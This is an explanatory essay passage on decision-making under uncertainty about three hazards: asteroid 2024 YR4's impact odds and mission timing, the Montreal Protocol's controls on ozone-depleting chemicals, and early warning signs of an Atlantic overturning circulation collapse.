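In reality, places near the middle of the strip are more likely than places near the ends. With a bell curve, the probability is roughly

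p ≈ w / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where w is the width of the target, d is the best estimate of the distance, and σ is a third of the uncertainty in the table. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, put the edge of the target 8,200 km either side of the Earth's centre, so w is 16,400 km. That is wider than the planet itself because gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. For 18 February the formula gives 3.1%, and for 23 February 0.005%, close to NASA's figures. For a fixed d, the probability rises until σ has shrunk to the same size as d, then falls. The closer the eventual miss, the higher the probability can climb first.

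Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, said the odds of an impact commonly rise before they drop to zero, according to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*. But the odds also rise for an asteroid that is going to hit. If the estimates are sound, of 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact, one will hit, and about 33, including that one, will reach 3%. The rise therefore wasn't evidence of a false alarm, and officials on 18 February should have been as worried as a 3.1% chance warranted, whether the figure had been rising or falling.

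### Two scales for ranking the threat

The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999 to communicate with the public, rates each possible impact from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. The rating combines the probability of a collision with its consequences, which depend mainly on the energy released. According to NASA, the rating does not depend on the time remaining. Time appears only in the advice attached to some levels. At levels 3 and 4, for example, the threat deserves the attention of public officials if the encounter is less than a decade away, and at level 6 governments may need contingency plans if it is less than three decades away.

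2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. Only the asteroid Apophis has ranked higher. It reached level 4 in December 2004 because it is about 375 metres across and its estimated chance of impact had risen to almost 3%. That alert ended within days, after astronomers found Apophis in archived images.

The scale is coarse. For an object that would cause only local destruction, the next level after 3 is 8, a certain collision, so 2024 YR4 would have stayed at 3 even if its impact probability had risen to 50%. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, stressed when he revised it that further tracking almost always lowers the level to 0 (Rayl 2005). The description of level 3 now includes this point.

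Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares a possible impact with the ordinary risk from all asteroids of at least the same energy over the same period. Surf Wiki, an open reference site, gives the formula as

P = log₁₀ [p / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

Here p is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until it, E is its energy in megatons, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least that large. On 18 February 2025, p was 0.031, T was 7.84 and E was 7.7. That makes f about 0.0059, or one such impact every 170 years, and f × T about 0.046:

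P = log₁₀ (0.031 / 0.046) ≈ −0.17

NASA's published score was −0.18, and rounding probably explains the difference. A score of 0 would mean that the asteroid's risk equaled the background risk. Even when its estimated risk peaked, 2024 YR4 was only about two-thirds as likely to hit the Earth by December 2032 as some other asteroid of its size or larger.

The Palermo scale includes the years remaining before impact. For the same probability and energy, an impact one year away would score about +0.7 and one 50 years away about −1.0. But the score doesn't reflect what anyone could do in that time, so an asteroid that will arrive too soon to stop can outrank one that engineers could still deflect if they started this year.

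### When the warning network and the mission planners act

In 2017, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which advises on space missions against asteroids, agreed the thresholds for action set out in its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

| Action | Probability above | Size above | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | 1% | 10 m | Any |
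| Preparation on the ground begins | 10% | 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning mission options | 1% | 50 m | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. The minimum size for preparation on the ground is low because an object only about 18 metres across caused surprising effects at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

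In late January 2025 astronomers thought 2024 YR4 was probably 40 to 90 metres across, so it might have been too small for mission planning. But the thresholds use brightness when an asteroid's size is unknown, and 2024 YR4 was easily bright enough. It therefore qualified for both a warning and mission planning as soon as its chance of impact passed 1%. That chance never came near the 10% needed for preparation on the ground.

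Planning for a space mission starts at a 1% chance of impact, but planning for an evacuation starts only at 10%. SMPAG's reason is that planners on the ground need to know the corridor where the asteroid could fall, which a higher probability makes possible. Response time also justifies the difference, because a spacecraft takes years to build and fly, whereas an evacuation can wait until astronomers know the impact site. The thresholds cover only planning, which costs little, and not how probable an impact must be before anyone pays for a spacecraft.

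### How hard one would have to push

A spacecraft can deflect an asteroid by crashing into it and changing its speed slightly, so that it reaches the Earth's orbit a little early or late. A change of 1 cm per second adds up to about 315 km of drift in a year. Since it also changes the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, the full displacement is typically about three times as large. The push needed is then roughly

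change in speed ≈ distance / (3 × time)

Moving an asteroid 8,200 km requires changing its speed by about 0.9 cm per second if the push comes ten years before impact, 1.7 at five years and 8.7 at one year, so halving the time doubles the required change.

In 2022 NASA tested the method with DART, a spacecraft of about 580 kg that hit Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid, at about 6 km per second. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by about 0.27 cm per second. By the rough rule, a push of that size would need to come about 32 years before an impact to prevent it. But 2024 YR4 probably has about a seventeenth of Dimorphos's mass, so a similar collision might change its speed by about 5 cm per second.

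Deflecting so small an asteroid may break it. Barbee and colleagues advise keeping the change in its velocity below a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which material leaves its surface for good. For the median estimate of 2024 YR4's mass, that limit is about 0.34 cm per second. A stronger push might split the asteroid into large pieces whose paths are hard to predict. They estimate that destroying it instead, by scattering it into fragments no larger than 10 metres, would take a change of at least ten times the escape velocity, or about 34 cm per second. An impact like DART's would probably fall between these two thresholds, breaking 2024 YR4 without destroying it safely.

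Barbee and colleagues calculated the push needed to make the asteroid miss the Moon, by then the only body it could still hit. In the worst case, the push was 0.22 cm per second in November 2028, when the asteroid would be closest to the Sun, and 310 cm per second about 50 days before impact. The later push was about 1,400 times as large, with a thirtieth of the time left. The rough rule fails here because the effect of a push builds up over whole orbits, and the asteroid would have only about one orbit left after November 2028.

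The Earth is a much wider target. Scaling up the same figures shows that pushing 2024 YR4 across the full 16,400 km would have required a velocity change of about 1.4 cm per second even in November 2028, four times the limit for keeping the asteroid whole. Deflecting it without breaking it would have been realistic only if it had been heading for the edge of the Earth.

### Which missions had to start before the proof

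The Moon stayed within the strip of possible asteroid positions when the Earth dropped out of it, and the chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3% by June 2025. The main danger was to astronauts and satellites, since debris from the impact could have raised the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) estimates a chance of about 1% that the asteroid would hit the Moon and at least a tenth of the escaping debris would reach the Earth. It also notes that planetary defence had generally covered only impacts on the Earth.

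Barbee and colleagues looked for missions that could fly if astronomers confirmed that the asteroid would hit the Moon. They judged deflection impractical, but found launch dates for missions to study the asteroid and to destroy it, either by hitting it with a heavy, fast spacecraft or by setting off a nuclear explosion close to its surface. The launch dates depend mainly on the asteroid's orbit, so they are also a rough guide to when missions could have launched if it had threatened the Earth.

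The latest start date for each also depends on how long the spacecraft takes to build. In an exercise with a hypothetical asteroid, NASA called about three years an aggressive schedule by historical standards. ScienceAlert wrote that nobody had designed and launched a purpose-built mission of this kind so quickly. Subtracting three years from the launch dates therefore gives an optimistic estimate.

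| Mission | Best or possible launch dates | Latest start on a three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Late 2028 | Late 2025 |
| Destruction by nuclear explosion | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Late 2026 to late 2028 |
| Destruction by collision | April 2030 to April 2032 | April 2027 to April 2029 |

In 2025 astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid again until about June 2028. The reconnaissance mission would have had to start more than two years before that, and a nuclear or collision mission would have had to start more than a year before to meet the earliest launch dates. Only missions with later launch dates could have waited for the 2028 observations, and not even those could have waited if the spacecraft took five years to build.

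Skipping reconnaissance would have made the later missions riskier, because engineers need to know the asteroid's mass to choose how much force to use. Barbee and colleagues considered masses from 51 million to 711 million kg, a fourteenfold range. They also considered diverting existing spacecraft. ScienceAlert mentions OSIRIS-APEX, which is on its way to Apophis. Diverting it would shorten the response time but sacrifice some or all of its original mission.

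Whether to start building a mission at a 3% chance of impact depends on how much of the spending can wait. Suppose 2024 YR4 had still posed that risk when it faded from view, and that a mission with an illustrative cost of $1 billion would have prevented all the damage. Spending the full amount at once would be worthwhile only if an impact would cause more than about $32 billion in damage. If engineers could instead spend $100 million on design and slow-to-build parts, and still finish in time after the 2028 observations, they would spend the other $900 million only if an impact was certain. The expected cost would then be about $128 million, and the mission would be worthwhile if the damage would exceed about $4 billion. The reduction in expected cost is the option value of delaying most of the spending until after the observations.

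Astronomers learned that the asteroid would miss the Moon without having to wait until 2028. Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit saw a chance to find it with the James Webb Space Telescope, and their observations on 18 and 26 February 2026 showed that it would pass the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 km (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that the telescope had two brief opportunities to pick out the faint asteroid against a sparse background of stars with well-known positions. The observations also rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

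Astronomers learned whether the asteroid would hit the Moon a few months too late to start a reconnaissance mission for launch in late 2028, assuming a three-year schedule. But they learned it more than two years earlier than expected, before the latest start date for every collision and nuclear mission in the table. For those missions, a few hours of telescope observations helped as much as cutting two years from the time it takes to build a spacecraft.

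## Ozone-depleting chemicals: controls agreed before the cause was settled

The threat from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike that from an asteroid, grew each year that scientists studied it, because factories kept making the gases and they stayed in the air. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and as solvents. They do not burn, and hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

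In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was a danger. CFCs would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

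The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Molina and Rowland had worked this out from laboratory reaction rates before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

### Early bans, then a decade of shifting estimates

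The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s because of this theory. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, and other propellants and hand pumps were cheap. The European Community chose to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% and limit production capacity.

The case for further controls then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

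| Year of estimate | Eventual ozone loss | State of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | US agencies were preparing the spray ban |
| 1979 | About 16% | The American ban was in force |
| 1982 | 5–9% | A US plan for wider limits had stalled |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Treaty talks had produced no limits |

The estimates changed because chemists kept correcting the reaction rates. A government that followed the latest estimate would have relaxed its policy in 1984, just before the worst news arrived. World production had fallen after 1974, but by 1984 it was rising again as other uses grew.

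In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. No model had predicted such a loss. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and the scientists in charge were still checking them.

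### What was still in dispute on the day of signing

Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Susan Solomon and colleagues had proposed in 1986 that icy clouds in the polar stratosphere convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Other researchers thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, in which case chemicals were not the cause. A third theory was that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Ground measurements in Antarctica in 1986 had found unusual amounts of reactive chlorine, which favoured the first explanation but did not rule out the others.

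It was also unclear whether ozone had declined outside Antarctica. One satellite record showed a large worldwide drop, but the instrument was deteriorating and exaggerated the loss. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Antarctic hole played no formal part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. It probably still helped by alarming the public. The negotiators relied mainly on models that projected moderate losses decades ahead but could not reproduce the hole.

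In late August, a converted spy plane flying from southern Chile measured about 100 times the usual amount of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) inside the ring of winds around Antarctica, while ozone there was still fairly plentiful. When the plane flew into the hole on 16 September, which happened to be the day of the signing, ozone had dropped steeply in just the places where chlorine monoxide was high. Rising air could not explain that pattern, and the solar theory required high levels of nitrogen compounds, but the aircraft measured unusually low levels.

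In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed and before it came into force, an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The panel had rechecked the satellite and ground records, and it also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by about 2–3% since 1969. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

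### Why one year's delay costs five

Even after a ban, chlorine and bromine compounds of this kind remain in the atmosphere for decades, the Ozone Secretariat notes. The Secretariat is the UN office that administers the treaty. If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/τ)

CFC-12, the main refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61% of any amount emitted remains after 50 years (e^(−50/100) ≈ 0.61) and 37% after a century. CFC-11 lasts about half as long, and about 38% of it remains after 50 years.

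In the mid-1980s the amount of CFC-12 in the air was growing by roughly 4% a year. If all emissions had stopped, it would have fallen by only 1% a year, so undoing one year's growth would have taken four years. Each year of delay therefore postponed the return to any earlier level by about five years, counting the year itself. Waiting another decade for conclusive measurements would have postponed it by about 50 years, assuming that emissions kept growing as before and then stopped completely.

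Waiting until instruments detect ozone loss also commits the world to further loss, because CFCs take several years to reach the stratosphere and those sealed inside refrigerators and foams leak out over decades. Chlorine and bromine in the Antarctic stratosphere did not peak until around 2000, about 15 years after Farman and his colleagues published their findings.

Each year's emissions made some further ozone loss unavoidable, but there was no single point of no return for the whole harm. Ozone forms again naturally once the chlorine is gone, so the damage to the layer is reversible, but recovery is very slow and does not help people who develop skin cancer in the meantime. A near-total halt to emissions in the mid-1970s might have prevented the Antarctic hole, but scientists were then warning of a gradual loss of several per cent, and no government was considering such a drastic step.

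### A treaty that was too weak, and easy to strengthen

The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and were used mainly in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these steps by ten years.

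Those cuts would not have stopped CFC-12 from accumulating. If the amount in the air was growing by 4% a year while 1% broke down, annual emissions must have equalled about 5% of that amount. Just to stop the growth, emissions had to fall to 1%, a cut of 80%. Halving them would have left them at 2.5% of the amount in the air in 1987, and the gas would have kept accumulating until it reached 2.5 times that amount.

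But the treaty required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. The first review came before the first cut, so if the theory had been disproved by then, governments could have cancelled the cuts with little more than a freeze in effect. Much of the irrecoverable spending was still to come, so the schedule limited the cost of a false alarm.

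The treaty's rules also shortened the response time. The parties can tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a qualified majority if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Countries have to ratify an amendment only when adding new chemicals. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The London meeting also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. The Ozone Secretariat says that governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years, and that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

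The parties have used the same process to correct their own solutions. Industry first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are "very powerful greenhouse gases", according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), so in 2016 the parties added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

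Revising the controls depends on measuring what is in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although declared production was close to zero. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the discovery. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still do not match what countries report. At the November 2026 meeting governments asked for more analysis of this mismatch, but the Ozone Secretariat says they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

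The scientific reviews also follow a schedule, whether or not there is a crisis. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, published a timetable for the 2026 assessment with dates for drafts, outside review and a final meeting in Geneva. Governments know years ahead when they will have to re-examine the evidence, which leaves less room to argue about whether a review is due.

### The world without controls

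How much the treaty achieved depends on what would have happened without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated this in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* Their model linked chemistry, sunlight and winds, so a loss of ozone cooled the stratosphere and changed its circulation, which then affected the remaining ozone. They assumed production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year indefinitely.

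In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe depletion over the poles lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

Simulated ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then almost vanished within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Measurements of that layer alone would have been reassuring for seven decades, although losses elsewhere would have been obvious by the time it collapsed.

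The scenario's main weakness is its assumption that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 production would have been about ten times as large as in 1987, and governments would surely have intervened long before then. The simulation therefore shows the danger of never acting, but it doesn't show how much difference it would have made to agree the treaty in 1997 instead of 1987.

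Chipperfield and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a 2015 study by stopping at 2013 and using actual weather. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011, and ozone loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. In 2021 Young and colleagues estimated that, without the treaty, ultraviolet damage to plants would have reduced the carbon stored in vegetation and soils enough to warm the world by an extra 0.5–1.0°C by the end of this century. This estimate is less certain because it depends on how plants respond to ultraviolet doses far above today's.

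Recovery is slow even with the controls. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), takes these dates from the assessment WMO published with the UN Environment Programme in 2022. The next assessment may change them. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists its executive summary and gives the end of 2026 as the date for the full report. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

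The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend or of whether the treaty has worked. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and reports that it would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

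### Was this an easy case?

A common objection is that the ozone case is a poor guide to harder problems. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could expect to sell the replacements. CFCs mattered far less to the economy than fossil fuels do. Partial cuts also reduced the harm roughly in proportion to their size.

Much of this objection is right, but substitutes were less ready than it suggests. Spray makers had them in the 1970s, but makers of refrigerators and electronics still lacked them in 1987. This was partly because DuPont had scaled back its research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it only in 1986, as controls became likely again. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but companies had little reason to spend years testing and producing them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The treaty also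 gave reluctant countries a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with countries that stayed out.

The objection is strongest on cost. Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. By the rule p × a × D > C, acting was then worthwhile if the theory had more than about a 0.6% chance of being right. Few of its critics could have claimed to be about 99.4% sure it was wrong. If the controls had cost a hundred times as much, the threshold would have been nearly 60%, and uncertainty about the cause of the hole would have been a much better reason to wait.

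## The Atlantic overturning circulation: warning signs that may come too late to use

In the ozone case, partial cuts reduced the harm roughly in proportion to their size. Partial cuts may achieve much less when the danger is a tipping point, because a system can recover after being pushed close to the threshold but may not recover after being pushed slightly past it. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) may have such a threshold.

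The AMOC carries warm, salty water north in the upper Atlantic. In the far north the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. The Atlantic moves heat northwards across the equator, while the Indian and Pacific Oceans move it from the equator towards the poles, according to *Atlantic overturning*, a review of the measurements. Global warming weakens the sinking by heating the surface water and by adding rain and meltwater, which dilute the salt.

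If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder, southern Europe would suffer extreme droughts, and the sea would rise along the north-east coast of North America. The land for growing wheat and maize, which supply two-fifths of the world's calories, would shrink by more than half. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* lists these effects and says a collapse would last for hundreds to thousands of years. Tropical rain belts would move away from farms that depend on them. How cold Europe became would depend partly on how much the rest of the world had warmed by then.

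### Two valleys and a ridge

If the circulation stopped, it might not restart by itself, because its own flow helps keep it going. It brings salt north, and salty water sinks more easily. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes less dense, and the flow weakens further. In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that a simple model with this feedback can have two stable states under the same conditions.

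One can picture the circulation as a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The left valley is its present state and the right valley is its collapsed state. Weather keeps nudging the ball, but it rolls back. As more fresh water enters the North Atlantic, the left valley gets shallower. At the tipping point the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the right one.

After the circulation collapses, reducing the extra fresh water a little makes the running state stable again but does not restart the circulation. Suppose the circulation collapses when the extra fresh water reaches 10 units and restarts only when it falls below 4. After collapsing at 10, it would not restart at 9, or even at 5. Shallow lakes behave similarly. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how the same lake can stay either clear and full of plants or cloudy and full of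 algae.

Nobody knows whether the real Atlantic has two such states. Ocean and climate models of every level of complexity can produce an abrupt, irreversible weakening if researchers add enough fresh water, but the amounts needed are often unrealistic.

### How slow recovery shows up in the data

A system close to a tipping point should take longer to recover from small disturbances, just as a ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow valley than in a deep one. This effect is called critical slowing down. Researchers can look for it in the ocean's ordinary fluctuations, so they don't need to disturb the ocean or know where the threshold is.

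Let λ be the recovery rate per year. The share of a disturbance that remains after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, about 37% remains if λ is 1, and about 78% if λ is 0.25. When recovery is slower, each year's value is closer to the previous year's, so the correlation between consecutive years rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

The fluctuations also get larger, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. Their variance is

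s² / (2λ)

where s is the strength of the random disturbances. When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance rises fourfold. It also rises if the disturbances get stronger, which has nothing to do with a tipping point, so the two signs are more convincing together than the variance alone.

Most of the change in λ comes late. In the simplest model of a tipping point, λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. The table shows a system that starts with λ = 1 and approaches its threshold steadily over 100 years.

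| Share of the approach completed | Recovery rate (λ) | Variance compared with the start | Correlation over one year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 25 |
| 94% | 0.25 | 4 | 0.78 | 6 |

A 40% rise in variance would leave 50 years of warning, but someone with a short, noisy record could easily mistake it for chance. By the time variance had risen fourfold, the change would be hard to miss, but only six years would remain.

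### A date for the collapse

Direct, continuous measurement of the AMOC began only in 2004, so researchers have to infer its earlier strength from other data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, where a weaker circulation should bring less heat. They removed the seasonal cycle and then subtracted twice the average global warming, since northern regions warm faster than the rest of the world.

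They calculated the variance and the month-to-month correlation within a moving 50-year window. Both rose above their natural range around 1970 and stayed there. To estimate when the circulation would reach the threshold, they fitted a version of the two-valley model in which the pressure on it starts to grow in 1924 and increases at a constant rate. One fitting method gave 2057, and another, which makes fuller use of the data, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. These dates estimate when the present stable state would disappear, and the circulation would take longer to run down.

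The article first gave a range of 2025 to 2095, as Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen later found two coding errors, which they disclosed with their updated files in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and the corrected article gives the later range. The result also depends on how the analysis allows for global warming. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the best estimate to 2123.

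The 95% range assumes the model is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that other mechanisms could make the uncertainty larger, and that the collapse might be only partial.

### The same method, with other data

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip, and the method predicted a tipping date every time. It assumes that a tipping point exists and estimates only when it will come, so it cannot identify a system that will never tip.

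They then applied it to other records of the Atlantic. One temperature dataset gave a date after the year 3000 with the index that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used, and after 4700 with a different index of the circulation. For some versions of a third dataset, nearly a quarter of the results were infinite.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each dataset handles missing measurements. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset behind the 2065 estimate fills the gaps with values close to the average. This makes the early decades look less variable than they were, so the variance rises as real measurements replace the filled-in values. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) raises the same objection to earlier work by Niklas Boers, a climate physicist who had reported warning signs in eight indices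 of the circulation. Climate models with no warning signs appeared to have them when sampled as sparsely as the historical ocean.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also doubt that the pressure on the circulation has grown at a constant rate or will continue to. Air pollution probably slowed the weakening in recent decades, and carbon dioxide would keep to its past trend only in an extreme scenario where fossil fuel use grows rapidly. The region south of Greenland may also have its own tipping point, in which case the warning might be real but concern a smaller event.

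None of this shows that the AMOC is safe. In the 2024 critique, Boers and his co-authors accept that several indices show slower recovery even after allowing for errors in the data. But when they carry the same errors through to the date, it ranges from 2050 to never. Planners can use evidence that a system has become less stable to decide whether to worry, but not to work out how late they can start acting.

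Warning signs can also fail to appear. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) describes how a random push, or a change too fast for the system to follow, can tip a system out of a stable state that still exists, so its recovery from small disturbances may not slow down first. Stephen Carpenter, an American ecologist, and his colleagues deliberately tipped a lake's food web by adding predatory fish, and detected warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) is less encouraging about lakes outside such experiments.

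### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the circulation can collapse, has collapsed before or will collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that global warming will weaken the AMOC, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate this effect from natural variation. Participants also broadly agreed that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. This judgment is harsher than that of Ben-Yami and colleagues because it applies to the signs themselves as well as to the dates.

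They disagreed most about whether the circulation has already weakened since about 1850. The titles of two recent preprints show how far apart researchers are: *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026).

Projections also differ, even when researchers use similar methods. In 2025, David Bonan and colleagues used observations to decide which climate models to trust, and projected that the AMOC would weaken by 18–43% by 2100. In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues did the same with more kinds of observation and projected 43–59%. After the second result, Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer who has studied the AMOC for 35 years, said the chance of a collapse now seemed to exceed 50%, according to Ta Nea's *Κλιματικός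 συναγερμός* (2026). His figure is an expert judgement, not a finding of the study, and other specialists told Live Science that it is still unclear which projections are most likely.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, found in 2021 that none of the latest models showed an abrupt collapse before 2100. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the IPCC had only medium confidence in this conclusion, down from high confidence in an earlier report. The finding also provides little information about when a collapse becomes unavoidable. Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and colleagues (2025) studied simulations that continue past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation can shut down next century after the winter mixing that feeds it fails this century.

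In simulations by Phil Holden of the Open University and his colleagues, an average of 84 years passed between the point of no return and the full collapse. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, a Croatian news report on the study, gives a 10% chance that collapse is already unavoidable if emissions peaked in 2025, and 23% in a more realistic scenario. If the world reached net-zero emissions only in 2100, the chance would rise to as much as 80%. These figures come from one model with known limitations, and other models may give very different ones. But if the gap is anything like 84 years, a government that waited for an obvious collapse would be decades too late to prevent it.

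Some researchers look for physical signs instead of statistical ones. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. This transport reached a minimum before the AMOC collapsed in their simulation. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) used a more detailed ocean model, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites show a gradual northward drift since 1993 but no such jump. A jump of that size would be much easier to recognise than a change in variance, but it has preceded a collapse only in a simulation. It might also come too late for a slow response.

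### Does a sign leave enough time?

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's calculations suggest that a statistical warning would be usable for about 40 years. With 50 years of data, a rise in variance becomes reliably detectable only after the pressure on the circulation has covered a little over half the distance to the threshold. After about 85% of the distance, the warning loses its value because a random disturbance would on average tip the circulation within another 50 years or so. They estimate that the whole approach takes 133 years, so the warning is usable from about 59 years before the threshold until about 20 years before it.

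The actual warning would be even shorter, because each estimate describes the middle of a 50-year window and researchers cannot calculate it until 25 years after that midpoint. For example, the rise that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen date to around 1970 depends on data up to about 1995. Researchers would get the first reliable sign about 34 years before the threshold, and only 14 years before tipping by chance became a serious danger.

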